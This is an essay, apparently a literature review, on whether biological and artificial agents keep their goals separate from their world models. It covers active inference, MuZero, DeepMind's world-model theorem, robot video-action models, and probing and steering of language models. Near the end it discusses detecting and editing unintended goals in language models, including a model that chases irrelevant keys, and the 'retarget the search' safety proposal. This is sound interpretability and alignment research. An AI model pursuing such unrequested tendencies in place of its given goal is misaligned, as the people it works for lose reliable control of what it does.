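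In *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022) reach a compatible conclusion from within active inference. They accept that its mathematics has no term labelled "desire", but argue that this does not contradict the everyday view that people have beliefs, desires and intentions. According to Junker and colleagues, Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer identify terms in the formula for expected free energy that do what desires do.

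#### One kind of neural state

Anatomy provides some support for the idea that the brain uses the same kind of state for beliefs and desires. Clark cites work by Adams and colleagues on the connections that run down from the motor cortex towards the spinal cord. These look more like the connections that run down through the visual system, which carry predictions according to predictive processing, than like the ones that carry sensory information up through it. If the motor connections carried commands, one might expect the opposite. But this evidence concerns how the brain controls movement, and it doesn't show whether the wish to find a lost mother is a prediction too.

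Other findings count against this view. The value cells of the orbitofrontal cortex and the place cells of the hippocampus seem to have different functions. A defender of predictive processing could say that both kinds of cell make predictions, one about value and the other about place. But this stretches the meaning of "prediction", and they would still be different predictions in different parts of the brain.

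A theory that closely links desires to predictions may still need more than predictions. *Desire and motivation in predictive processing* proposes that people's feelings help to set the precision of their predictions, so that they tend to experience their surroundings as a field of inviting affordances. A thirsty walker, for instance, might experience a stream as inviting a drink. This plausibly explains how affordances could invite actions as well as permit them, but the feeling that helps to set the precision is then distinct from the prediction it strengthens.

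Whether beliefs and desires are physically alike also matters less than it seems, because two neural states of exactly the same kind could be used differently, like the shopper's list and the detective's.

#### No difference in how they work

In 2020, Friston, Clark and Van de Cruys wrote that "there is no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions". Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, including Friston, take a very different view in a paper on how to measure agency in AI systems (2026, in *Active Inference*). They write that active inference "explicitly preserves" the structure of beliefs and desires. An agent's beliefs are its probabilities for the possible states of the world, and its desires are its preferences among observations. It can therefore believe that it is in one situation while wanting to observe something else, and the tension between the two drives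 its choices.

This is partly because Wilson and colleagues are describing the planning version of the theory, which stores preferences separately. They agree with Smith and colleagues about what the theory allows, but neither paper is evidence about what brains do, because the people who build these models put the separation there. Outcome devaluation experiments in animals provide better evidence. A moderately trained rat presses a lever less when its wants change, even though its knowledge of the lever stays the same. This would be hard to explain if desires worked exactly as beliefs do.

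The control of movement is the most likely exception. Yon and colleagues accept that some levels of the brain might not distinguish between beliefs and desires, as long as others do. The predicted feel of a hand on a mug could well be a fused state, even if the woman reaches for the mug because she wants coffee and believes it contains some. She may have information that only guides her hand, as the patient D.F. did when she posted a card, and that serves a separate goal.

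Noor Sajid and colleagues simulated an agent whose preferences change in the same way as its beliefs. As Junker and colleagues describe it, the agent first explores its surroundings and then learns to prefer whatever it observes most often. When it encountered obstacles more often than the goal, it learned to prefer the obstacles and sought them out. Junker and colleagues imagine the same agent in an Italian village with one restaurant. It orders dishes at random until it happens to have eaten spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, then concludes that it likes spaghetti and orders it for the rest of its life. People do sometimes come to like what they are used to, but a woman who has eaten in the same canteen every weekday for ten years can know exactly what lunch will taste like and still wish it were something else.

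## Do agents trained by reward separate their goals from their world models?

Designers of active inference agents usually put the agents' preferences in a separate table. An agent that learns by trial and error instead learns from *reward*, a number that scores what it does. Its value function estimates future reward, usually giving slightly less weight to later rewards than to immediate ones.

Like the robot that learned only the way to bay 3, such an agent may not learn about things that don't affect its reward. So even if it has a world model, that model may be useful for only one goal.

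### A model that confuses two doors

Suppose a robot can pull either of two levers. The left lever opens a red door and the right lever opens a blue door, and each door leads to a charger worth 10 points. The robot works out the value of pulling a lever like this:

value of pulling the lever = immediate reward + 0.9 × value of the situation that follows

Pulling a lever gives no immediate reward, so each lever has a value of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the robot's model wrongly predicts that both levers open the red door, the values are still 9, so the mistake doesn't reduce the robot's reward. The mistake starts to matter when somebody removes the charger behind the red door, leaving only the one behind the blue door.

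| | Left lever | Right lever |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, both doors count | 9 | 9 |
| Faulty model, both doors count | 9 | 9 |
| Accurate model, only the blue door counts | 0 | 9 |
| Faulty model, only the blue door counts | 0 | 0 |

Even if an engineer gave the robot the new values for the two doors, the robot would still have no reason to prefer the right lever while its model was faulty.

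Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call two models *value equivalent* if they give the same results in calculations like these for every policy and value function in a chosen set. A *value-equivalent model* has to predict rewards and values correctly, but not the world's other features. Grimm and colleagues argue that an agent with limited memory should learn such a model, because it then uses no memory on irrelevant details such as the pattern of the wallpaper. They also prove that fitting a small model as closely as possible to what happens next can miss another model of the same type that would have given exactly the right values.

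The faulty model is value equivalent to the accurate one only while both doors count. If the designer adds "only the blue door counts" to the set of value functions, the faulty model is no longer value equivalent. Each sufficiently different policy or value function rules out more models, until only the accurate one remains. The warehouse robot has 1,000 situations and 10 actions, so 10 suitably varied policies and 1,000 independent value functions would be enough.

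This is a weaker kind of fusion than the chick's. The robot's model and its values are separate parts, and the model alone doesn't direct the robot to either lever. But the old goal determined which facts the model kept, so replacing the values works only for new goals that depend on those facts.

### Where MuZero's model worked

The best-known system with such a model is MuZero, which DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2020. It matched an earlier program, AlphaZero, in superhuman play at Go, chess and shogi, and achieved the best results of its time on Atari video games. AlphaZero used the actual rules to search through possible moves, but MuZero had to learn a model for this.

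The model turns the present position into a list of numbers and predicts how that list changes with each move. In training, MuZero runs the model forward along part of a game it has already played. At every step it reduces the errors in three predictions:

- the reward, which it compares with the reward the move actually earned
- the policy, which it compares with how often its search tried each move
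- the value, which it compares with the rewards of the next several moves plus the search's estimate of what follows

None of these targets requires the list of numbers to match the next position, so the model could confuse the two doors without any penalty.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how good these models are. The researchers trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a moving cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They then compared each model's predicted total reward for a sequence of actions with the total the sequence actually earned.

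The model's predictions for the agent's own behaviour were very accurate one or two steps ahead but got worse over 5 or 10 steps. The researchers also tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other games, and found that the model's predictions were worse for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models also gave inaccurate evaluations of the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits planning, because a search won't find a better policy if the model underestimates its value.

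A learned policy normally guides MuZero's search, as it does AlphaGo's. When He and colleagues removed this guidance and had the search estimate values by playing at random inside MuZero's learned model, the search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it partly worked, but much less well than a search with the true rules. When the policy guided the search again, searching did better than the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but not in Breakout.

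MuZero's policy and model were nominally separate, but the model was reliable mainly for actions the policy already favoured. A new goal would probably require actions the old policy avoided, for which the model was least reliable. This is an inference from the results of He et al., who never changed the rewards. They also didn't compare MuZero's model with one trained on the same games to predict the next screen, so their experiments don't show how much of the problem comes from MuZero's training targets. The screen-predicting model would also have seen few examples of the actions the agent avoided.

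Since then, designers have given latent models, which predict lists of numbers instead of pictures, other things to predict. EfficientZero, a successor to MuZero, is also trained to make its predicted list match the one it computes from the next real screen. The Dreamer systems learn to reconstruct what the agent sees. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* describes newer models, such as V-JEPA, that learn from video without reward. Someone can supply a goal afterwards, such as a picture of the desired outcome.

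A model that learns without reward isn't limited by an old goal, but it can still leave things out. If it turned every picture into the same list of numbers, it could predict the next list perfectly, but the lists would contain no information about the world. LeWorldModel, another recent design, prevents this by requiring the lists to be spread out in a particular way.

### How choices reveal a world model

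MuZero had one objective in each game, to score or to win. *General agents contain world models*, by Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is about agents that can pursue many goals in the same environment. The paper's proof recovers a world model from the agent's choices, under some simplifying assumptions.

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. It can observe the full state, and the probabilities of an action's results in a given state never change. The agent receives a goal, which may have several steps, and the number of steps is the goal's *depth*. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine or find an engineer. The *failure rate* measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. With a failure rate of 0.1, it succeeds at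 each goal, up to a given depth, at least 90 percent as often as the best possible agent.

If a competent maintenance robot looks for an engineer instead of attempting a repair, the repair is probably the less promising option. The proof uses a more exact version of this inference. Suppose a stiff door opens 70 percent of the time when a robot pushes it, and a researcher who can't see the door wants to find out this number. She offers the robot a choice of two goals. Both require pushing the door 10 times, but one requires it to open at most *k* times and the other requires it to open more than *k* times. The robot's first move shows which goal it has chosen. Since it can't change the door's chance of opening, it does best to choose the likelier result.

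| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* openings | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than 5 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | More than 6 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most 7 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most 8 |

The best possible robot switches at 7, so the researcher estimates the chance as 0.7. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 must make the same choices, because the worse option is always less than 90 percent as likely as the better one. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 could choose wrongly at 6 or 7, so it might switch anywhere from 6 to 8, and her estimate could range from 0.6 to 0.8.

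In general, the error of the estimate is never larger than this:

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √(2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

Here *p* is the true probability, *p̂* the estimate, *n* the greatest depth at which the agent is competent, and *δ* its failure rate. For a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the largest possible error is √(0.5 ÷ 45), or about 0.105, at depth 51, and √(0.5 ÷ 180), or about 0.053, at depth 201. The first move takes one step and each push takes two, one to get to the door and one for the result, so these depths correspond to 25 and 100 pushes, and four times as many pushes halve the largest possible error.

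An agent that often fails can still have an accurate model. With a failure rate of 0.9, the guarantee of 0.053 would hold at a depth of 1,801. The bound is much less informative about rare events. If something happens 1 percent of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 at depth 201 could be wrong about its probability by slightly more than 1 percentage point, so an agent that is very competent by this standard could have a model in which a one-in-a-hundred accident never happens.

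A world model is necessary only when goals take several steps, so the result doesn't apply to short-sighted agents, which pursue only goals they must reach immediately after their first action. If a robot has to light a lamp with its next press, it needs to know which of two buttons is more likely to work, but not whether that button works 60 or 90 percent of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could recover the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if it always chose perfectly.

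They also tested the method on agents that learned from records of random wandering in a small artificial world with 20 situations and 5 actions. With longer records, the agents could achieve deeper goals, and the models recovered from their choices became more accurate at about the rate the formula predicts. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption, yet the average error was low. This is encouraging for the method, but a world of 20 situations is far simpler than an office corridor.

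*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Santiago Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random, but requires a failure rate below 0.5. An agent that flipped a coin between the researcher's two goals would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, so a higher limit would include agents from whose choices the researcher could learn nothing. The guarantee is also weaker than in the original result. With a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the largest possible error is about 0.19 at depth 51 and 0.08 at depth 201.

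Cifuentes's extension to agents that can't see their whole surroundings shows less than it seems to. The goals refer to the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without any sign that it has. The goals also have no time limit, so a robot that wanders at random will eventually push the door as often as the goal requires, and only its first move takes any knowledge. Cifuentes accepts that the result might be false if agents were penalized for taking longer. If the goals referred only to what the agent could observe, an agent that observed nothing could do perfectly well without a world model.

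### What the theorem leaves open

The researcher who questions the robot about the door ends up with a table of probabilities, but the robot may contain no such table. In principle, it could store a ready-made response for every combination of goal and history, like the fused warehouse design but much larger. The probability that the door opens would then be implicit in the point where the responses switch. As with the warehouse tables, one change in the surroundings could make many entries wrong. Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

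In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), Li, Viégas and Wattenberg propose looking inside the network instead. They point out that a program could predict every board in a game of tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves, and that calling this a model of the game would be unhelpful. On their definition, a network has a world model if a simple function, such as a weighted sum, can recover a simplified state of the world from the network's internal activity. The model counts as learned only if the same kind of function can't recover that state from the network's input. In their example, the network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner encodes the robot's position on a floor plan.

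A network could pass one of these tests and fail the other. Li and colleagues test only whether a network represents the present state, and they leave the effects of actions to later work. The theorem is about the effects of actions, regardless of what is inside the network. Neither test shows whether an agent separates its goals from its world model.

The theorem also can't show that agents separate their goals from their knowledge, because it assumes that somebody supplies the goal from outside. The researcher can question the robot only because it accepts any goal she gives it. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that was trained for one reward and can't be given another. That agent's goal might be mixed up with everything it has learned.

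Such an agent's choices alone may not reveal its goal or its world model. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, researchers infer an agent's goal from its behaviour and a world model they already know. Richens and colleagues infer the world model from the behaviour and the goal. Somebody who knows only the behaviour can't use either method. For example, a warehouse robot that always takes the long way round might get a penalty for entering the fifth aisle, or it might have an outdated map that shows a shelf blocking that aisle.

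### Robots that act out a predicted video

Robot designers have recently built some systems with a single network and others with a separate world model and planner. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) compares two families of single-network systems. A *vision-language-action model* starts as a network trained on pictures and text, then learns to turn a camera image and a written instruction into movements. A *world action model* starts as a network that generates video, then learns to predict future camera images and the robot's movements together.

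There are two ways to break up this joint prediction, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* explains:

*P*(future, action) = *P*(action) × *P*(future | action) = *P*(future) × *P*(action | future)

Every term also depends on the instruction and on what the robot has seen so far. The first product combines a policy with a prediction of each action's outcome. The second combines a prediction of what will happen with an *inverse dynamics model*, which predicts the action that would produce that outcome.

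The two predictions are quite different. Suppose a robot can either grip a cup or push it. Gripping gets the cup off the table 90 percent of the time, and pushing knocks it off 10 percent of the time.

| | Told to lift the cup | Told to push the cup |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the robot grips | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Chance that the cup leaves the table if the robot grips | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance that the cup leaves the table if the robot pushes | 0.10 | 0.10 |
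| Overall chance that the cup leaves the table | 0.74 | 0.18 |

The second and third rows describe the cup and the gripper, whatever the robot has been told to do. The last row also depends on the instruction, because it depends on what the robot is about to do. It is similar to an intention to catch the nine o'clock train, which includes a picture of Friday morning that changes with the plan.

The world action model DreamZero works in this second way. Ye, Ge and colleagues (*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, 2026) built it at NVIDIA from a 14-billion-parameter video generator and trained it on about 500 hours of people operating a two-armed robot by remote control. In their formula, the instruction helps to predict the video, but the action depends only on the video and the positions of the robot's joints. The predicted video therefore both describes what will happen and directs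 the arms. Most of DreamZero's failures came from mistakes in the video, which the robot then carried out.

That is close to a fused state in a fairly capable machine. However, the instruction is a separate input, and changing it changes the video. Like the robot Toto, DreamZero has a goal that someone else can change.

Ye and colleagues compared DreamZero with two leading vision-language-action models, which they trained further on the same data. They scored how much of each task the robot finished in places and with objects it had never encountered. On 10 familiar kinds of task, DreamZero averaged 62.2 percent and the best competitor 27.4 percent. On 10 tasks not in the training data, such as untying shoelaces, the scores were 39.5 and 16.3 percent. On a different robot with a single arm, DreamZero averaged 49 percent on unfamiliar tasks but fully completed only 22.5 percent of its attempts,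 compared with 12.5 percent for the best competitor.

DreamZero's competitors often reached for an object and tried to grasp it whatever the instruction was, like the woman who grabbed a cup with the wrong hand because of where its handle was. Kadam and Parsa report a similar problem in other tests, where many vision-language-action models largely ignored the instruction. These models have a separate input for the goal, but training had evidently made the sight of an object influence their movements more. So a separate goal input doesn't guarantee that the goal guides what the robot does. DreamZero responded better to unfamiliar instructions than its competitors did, even though it ties prediction and action closely together.

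World action models don't always outperform vision-language-action models. *Physical AI* (2026) reports that π0.5, a vision-language-action model that was also one of DreamZero's competitors, did better than two versions of a world action model at folding towels with a real robot. Kadam and Parsa add that competing systems usually differ in their data and starting networks as well as their design, and that few experiments have compared the same robot with and without predictions of the future.

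One experiment used Fast-WAM, which learns to predict video during training but produces only actions when it controls a robot. *Motion Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that most of the improvement came from predicting video during training rather than predicting it while acting. If this holds more widely, robots could benefit from knowledge of how objects move without producing a forecast, but engineers would then have no video to check before the robot moved.

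Other single networks can use their predictions separately. When some of its inputs are hidden, the Unified Video Action model can predict what follows from a given action, or work out which action links two images. Cosmos Policy predicts actions, future situations and values together, and can compare several possible actions before choosing one. It completes 67.1 percent of the simulated kitchen tasks in the RoboCasa test.

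By the separability criterion, these predictions aren't fused, because the system can use the same description to evaluate an action it doesn't take. Yet there is no world model that an engineer could remove and replace. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team, 2026) similarly points out that a single internal model can produce pictures, descriptions of a situation or proposals for action, depending on the request. These robots meet the separability criterion but not the stricter requirement for a split design.

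### Robots with a separate planner

A robot with a separate planner and world model also needs a scoring rule, which compares the model's predictions with the goal. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) studies how far ahead such a robot can plan, using simulated tasks that took an expert between 16 and 53 steps. The world model predicted five steps ahead, and the planner selected the actions whose predicted outcome was closest to a picture of the goal.

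The planner could reliably identify good actions only when the target was five to ten steps away. A predictor 81 times larger didn't extend this range. The planner had difficulty completing whole tasks without help.

| How the robot planned for distant goals | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| By imagination alone, without new observations | 23% |
| By planning again after new observations | 30% |
| By imagining as far ahead as the goal | 47% |
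| By aiming for nearby subgoals from an expert | 76% |

Errors in the world model explain little of the failure at 20 steps. When the researchers replaced the model with the simulator itself, which predicts every result perfectly, success still fell from 92 to 41 percent as the target moved from 5 to 20 steps away and the planner continued to look only five steps ahead. With the learned model, success at 20 steps was 40 percent.

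The fault was in the scoring rule. A gripper may have to move away from the goal position before it can grasp an object, but a rule that measures only closeness to the goal gives that move a worse score. The researchers could identify the fault because they were able to replace the world model and leave everything else unchanged. The same test would be much harder to run on DreamZero, where one network both predicts the video and moves the arms.

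A learned value function can correct a planner's scoring. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) tested a planner that had to reach places in a pair of connected rooms. Replacing a simple distance score with a learned estimate of value raised success from 70.7 to 95.3 percent for goals 25 steps away, and from 20 to 68 percent for goals 100 steps away. MuZero's value function and model learned from the same rewards, but with this method designers can improve how the planner scores an existing world model's predictions without changing the predictions themselves.

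The two approaches also work together. Alrasheed and colleagues found that success across their 16 tasks rose from 65 to 77 percent when a vision-language-action model proposed eight possible actions and a separate world model chose among them.

Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in October and November 2026. According to Kadam and Parsa, they control robot arms by planning the task and then writing and running code to carry it out, instead of producing movements directly. In these robots, a general-purpose model has to represent both the goal and how to reach it.

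## Do language models hold goals that can be found and changed on their own?

Anyone can change the goal of a general-purpose language model by changing its prompt, because the model predicts each *token* (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Replacing "book the cheapest ticket" with "book the fastest ticket" changes what the model will do without changing anything it learned in training. But training can also give a model tendencies that nobody asked for. To find out whether these tendencies are separate from what the model knows, researchers have to examine its internal activity as well as its answers.

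### Reading internal activity and changing it

A language model converts each token into a long list of numbers, then updates the list through a series of layers. *Attention heads*, small components in each layer, bring in information from earlier tokens. The model predicts the next token from the final list for the last token. These lists, called *activations*, exist only while the model processes a text, whereas its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same from one text to the next.

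*Probing* means training a separate program, usually a small one, to read a property of the text from the model's activations, without receiving the text itself. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes a well-known case in which researchers trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. Probes could then classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7 percent.

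A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use what the probe reads. The activations might just preserve the list of moves, and the probe might have learned to compute the board from them using the rules of Othello. To rule this out, researchers change the activations and watch what the model does. Goldstein and Levinstein's 2024 preprint of the same paper gives a simplified example. Suppose one activation is 1 when a square is black, 0 when it is empty and −1 when it is white. A researcher enters moves that make the square black, then changes the 1 to −1. If the model now predicts moves that fit a white piece on that square, it was using that activation to keep track of the board.

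*Steering* applies the same idea to behaviour. Researchers average a model's activations on prompts that express some behaviour, subtract the average for prompts that suppress it, and add the difference while the model is writing:

new activation = old activation + strength × direction

In *activation patching*, researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model is guiding a robot to a red door, but steers it towards a blue door after receiving activations from a run where the blue door was the goal. The copied activations must then have carried something that affects where the robot goes.

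### What would make an internal state a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for a belief-like state, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: the state is usually right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain its success.
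- *Coherence*: the state is roughly consistent, gives the same answer when someone rephrases a sentence, and extends to logical combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".
- *Uniformity*: researchers can read the state in the same way whether the subject is cities or numbers.
- *Use*: the state helps to determine what the model writes.

Earlier probes show why no single criterion is enough. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that were good at telling true statements from false ones, but their statements included no negations, such as "Penguins cannot fly" alongside "Penguins can fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent. The probes had apparently found something that only correlated with truth in the original statements. Coherence can mislead in the same way, because a probe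 that tracked what most Westerners believe would also give fairly consistent answers.

Later probes have done better. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that classified unambiguous statements with 94 percent accuracy from a single layer of Llama-3-8B. A model may therefore represent the right answer even when it gives a wrong one. But *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found consistent signs of truth only in more capable models, and it acknowledges that its probes probably detect a mixture of truth and widely held belief.

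Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four criteria to models that predict one token after another. They used linear probes, which take a weighted sum of activations, on both the main stream of activations and single attention heads. Large models strongly met the accuracy criterion and also met the use criterion, since steering along the probes' directions reliably changed their behavior. Probes trained on varied data found directions that worked across subjects, as uniformity requires. Coherence was only moderate. The results for single heads were particularly encouraging.

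The coherence result matters most for the question of fusion. The chick's response to the hen's food call, as Millikan describes it, is usually accurate and guides what the chick does. But it concerns only food, and the chick can't combine it with anything to represent "there is no food here" or "there is food here and a rat behind it". A state could therefore be accurate and guide action while still being fused. It is hard to tie a state to one response if it also enters into logical combinations.

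Some evidence suggests that models also keep descriptions with no immediate use. Suppose a hidden machine produces a string of letters, and two of its internal states make the next letter equally likely to be A but lead to different letters later on. A model could confuse the two states and still predict the next letter perfectly. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports experiments that altered only the part of a model's estimate that distinguishes such states, which makes no difference to the next token. Probes still detected the change in later layers, especially if the researchers had made it in the second half of the model. Later layers tended to undo changes made earlier. The results were similar for all the models except the Gemma family. A description can evidently survive inside a model without directing its next output, although the experiments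 don't show that the model later uses it.

### What activates a feature, and what does it make the model write?

A fused state has an input side, the situation that triggers it, and an output side, the response it produces. Researchers can examine both sides of the *features* found by a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations by adding together a few features from a list of thousands. Because the autoencoder uses only a few features at a time, many of them correspond to ideas that people recognise.

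Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured how closely the two sides match. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens most closely associated with it, using the model's own final step for turning activations into tokens. For the *input score*, they took the tokens that activate the feature most strongly and calculated what proportion are on this list. For the *output score*, they amplified the feature while the model continued the phrase "In my experience," and measured how likely the model was to write a token from the list. Three features show the range of results.

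| Main word on the list | Input score | Output score | What the model wrote when they amplified the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| primary | 0.82 | 0.000005 | "school", over and over |
| hair | 0 | 0.81 | a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair |
| contact | 0.87 | 0.22 | "lenses", over and over |

Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma-2 models, 6,800 in all. Most had a high input score and an output score near zero, or the reverse. Only a few, like the one for "contact", scored well on both. Input features were typical of the first half of each model, and output features were typical of the last third.

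The distinction is useful for steering. Researchers had usually chosen features by what activates them. When Arad and colleagues kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1, the average result on a steering benchmark rose from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer of the larger model. Asking for the desired text in the prompt still scored higher, at 1.08. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) finds that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, and *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) says their features can sometimes be used for control.

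These scores can't show that fused states are rare in language models, because both compare a feature with the same list of words. Suppose a feature becomes active when a text mentions a hawk and makes the model write "hide". If its list contained words like "hide" and "shelter", its output score would be high and its input score would be 0, since "hawk" isn't on the list. It would count as a pure output feature, even though it responds to a hawk and prompts hiding, as an alarm call does. The "hair" feature also has an input score of 0, but something must activate it.

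A high score on both sides isn't a sign of fusion either. A feature that activates on "contact" and promotes "lenses" just completes a common phrase. A better search would record which situations activate each feature and which responses it promotes, without requiring the same words on both sides. It would then check whether the model also uses the feature for anything else, as the separability criterion requires.

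### Looking for a goal in a maze

Features are small pieces of a model, and a goal may be spread across many of them. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a goal that was easy to define. They gave the open model GPT-OSS-20B text mazes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and asked it to move one square at a time to a goal square. Before the model reasoned about its move, they used a probe to classify every square as wall, open space, goal or the model's own position.

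The probe was right about roughly 70 percent of squares. A linear probe did much worse (39 percent on 11 by 11 mazes, against 76 percent for the first probe), so the model doesn't seem to store the map in a simple form. The first probe's best guess at the goal's position was off by less than two squares on average, even in the largest mazes.

The researchers then used these decoded maps to interpret the model's mistakes. About 58 percent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right if the decoded map had been correct. This suggests that the model often went wrong because it had an inaccurate picture of the maze, not because it was pursuing a different goal. The maps are only a rough guide, though, since the real maze predicted the model's moves slightly better overall than the maps did.

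Changing the goal was much harder than reading it. Arghal and colleagues copied in activations from mazes where the goal or the model's position was different. Replacing activations at a single layer had no effect, even at the kind of tokens where the probe had worked. The model's choices changed only when they replaced activations at every layer, and only at the tokens describing the maze or the token just before the move. Doing this at the maze tokens is much like giving the model a different maze to read.

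Other researchers have had similar difficulties. *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (2026) describes the goal of a robot-control model as spread over many tokens. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a probe could estimate how committed a model was to its next action (a correlation of 0.77), but neither steering nor transplanting activations at the same place reliably controlled that action. The activations could still have affected the action, because the experiments changed only certain layers and directions and included no intervention known to work for comparison.

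Smaller agents can be easier to redirect. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one that learned to solve box puzzles. The researchers found where it represented its planned route, and added the activity that meant "never go here" to squares on the shortest path. In successful trials, the agent still solved the puzzle but took a longer route, so they had changed its plan without changing its aim.

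GPT-OSS-20B also tended to move towards useless keys, although this was not in its instructions. Arghal and colleagues placed a key but no door in some mazes. The model still picked up the key 17 percent of the time, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards it. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67 percent of the time. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

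This looks like the effect of an affordance, as when patients with apraxia grab a cup with the wrong hand. The model may have a fused state that registers a key and directs a move towards it. It may instead combine the goal it was given with a false belief that it will need the key later. Its moves would be much the same in either case.

### Can anyone measure a goal at all?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that questions like this have an objective answer. When a mouse runs towards a piece of cheese, it may want that piece, or any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Each description fits its behaviour, and we could go on adding details forever. A goal can also depend on things outside the agent. A mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may be looking for cheese, though nothing inside it represents cheese.

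They also expect that looking inside a system won't help, because different systems can pursue the same goal in very different ways. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Neither linear nor nonlinear probes did better than chance.

This experiment is weak evidence about goals in language models. The probe compared the weights of hundreds of separately trained networks, which might do the same job with very different weights. A probe for a language model usually reads the activations of one network, where the meaning of each number is more stable. Sorting points into two groups is also a minimal goal, since the networks had no actions to choose between or consequences to predict. Søgaard's later work with Mendozza found belief-like states in activations, which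 is compatible with failing to find goals in weights.

Rajcic and Søgaard's evidence from biology is more relevant. They cite recordings from mice in which brain cells track how far the animal has got through a task, and argue that an animal doesn't have to represent a goal explicitly to reach it. If language models work like this, there may be no goal for a probe to find. Instead of probing, they recommend observing AI systems in realistic simulations. That is a sensible way to find out whether a system does harm, but we often can't tell a bad goal from a false belief by behaviour alone, as with the warehouse robot that always takes the long way round.

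Friedman and Duede (2026) argue more narrowly, in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, that a probe trained on labelled sentences can't tell belief from acceptance. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. Her acceptance guides what she says in court and has to be fairly consistent, so it can meet much the same criteria as belief. But a belief responds to evidence and stays the same in different contexts, whereas acceptance changes with the stakes. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to test models in many contexts, varying the evidence and the stakes, and to use probes as part of that work.

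If a model's internal estimate that a bridge is safe rises when the model has a strong reason to cross, the estimate isn't purely descriptive. Researchers could check for this by running the same probe while they change the reasons for crossing and keep the evidence about the bridge fixed.

Goldstein and Levinstein are confident that language models have internal representations, but they leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires. They argue that the models meet the main conditions philosophers have proposed for representing the world. The models' internal states carry information about the world, affect what the models write, and can be used in familiar kinds of reasoning. The structure of these states mirrors the structure of things like colours and directions, and training selected the states much as evolution selects traits. But beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions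 to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence for these inconclusive. The way models play games suggests that they pursue plans, but it doesn't settle whether their outputs are stable enough to be best explained by goals.

The condition about selection comes from theories like Millikan's. If training can give a model's states functions, it could presumably also produce fused states. However, training keeps a state because that state helps produce suitable text, so by Artiga's reasoning every state in a language model would direct something. This makes it more important to ask what else the model can do with the information a state carries.

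### Could engineers replace the goal and keep everything else?

A proposal for making AI systems safe, called "retarget the search", depends on the answer. As the essay *the pointer resolution problem* describes it, engineers would find the system's internal concept of what they want it to pursue, such as what its user intends, and the process inside it that searches for ways to reach a goal. Then they would rewire that process to aim at the concept.

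The proposal assumes that training produces something like a split design, in which a general-purpose search takes its target from one place and that target can be replaced. Human behaviour offers some support for this, since an employee can find a venue on Monday and settle a neighbour's complaint on Tuesday. But most people do much of what they do each day by routine.

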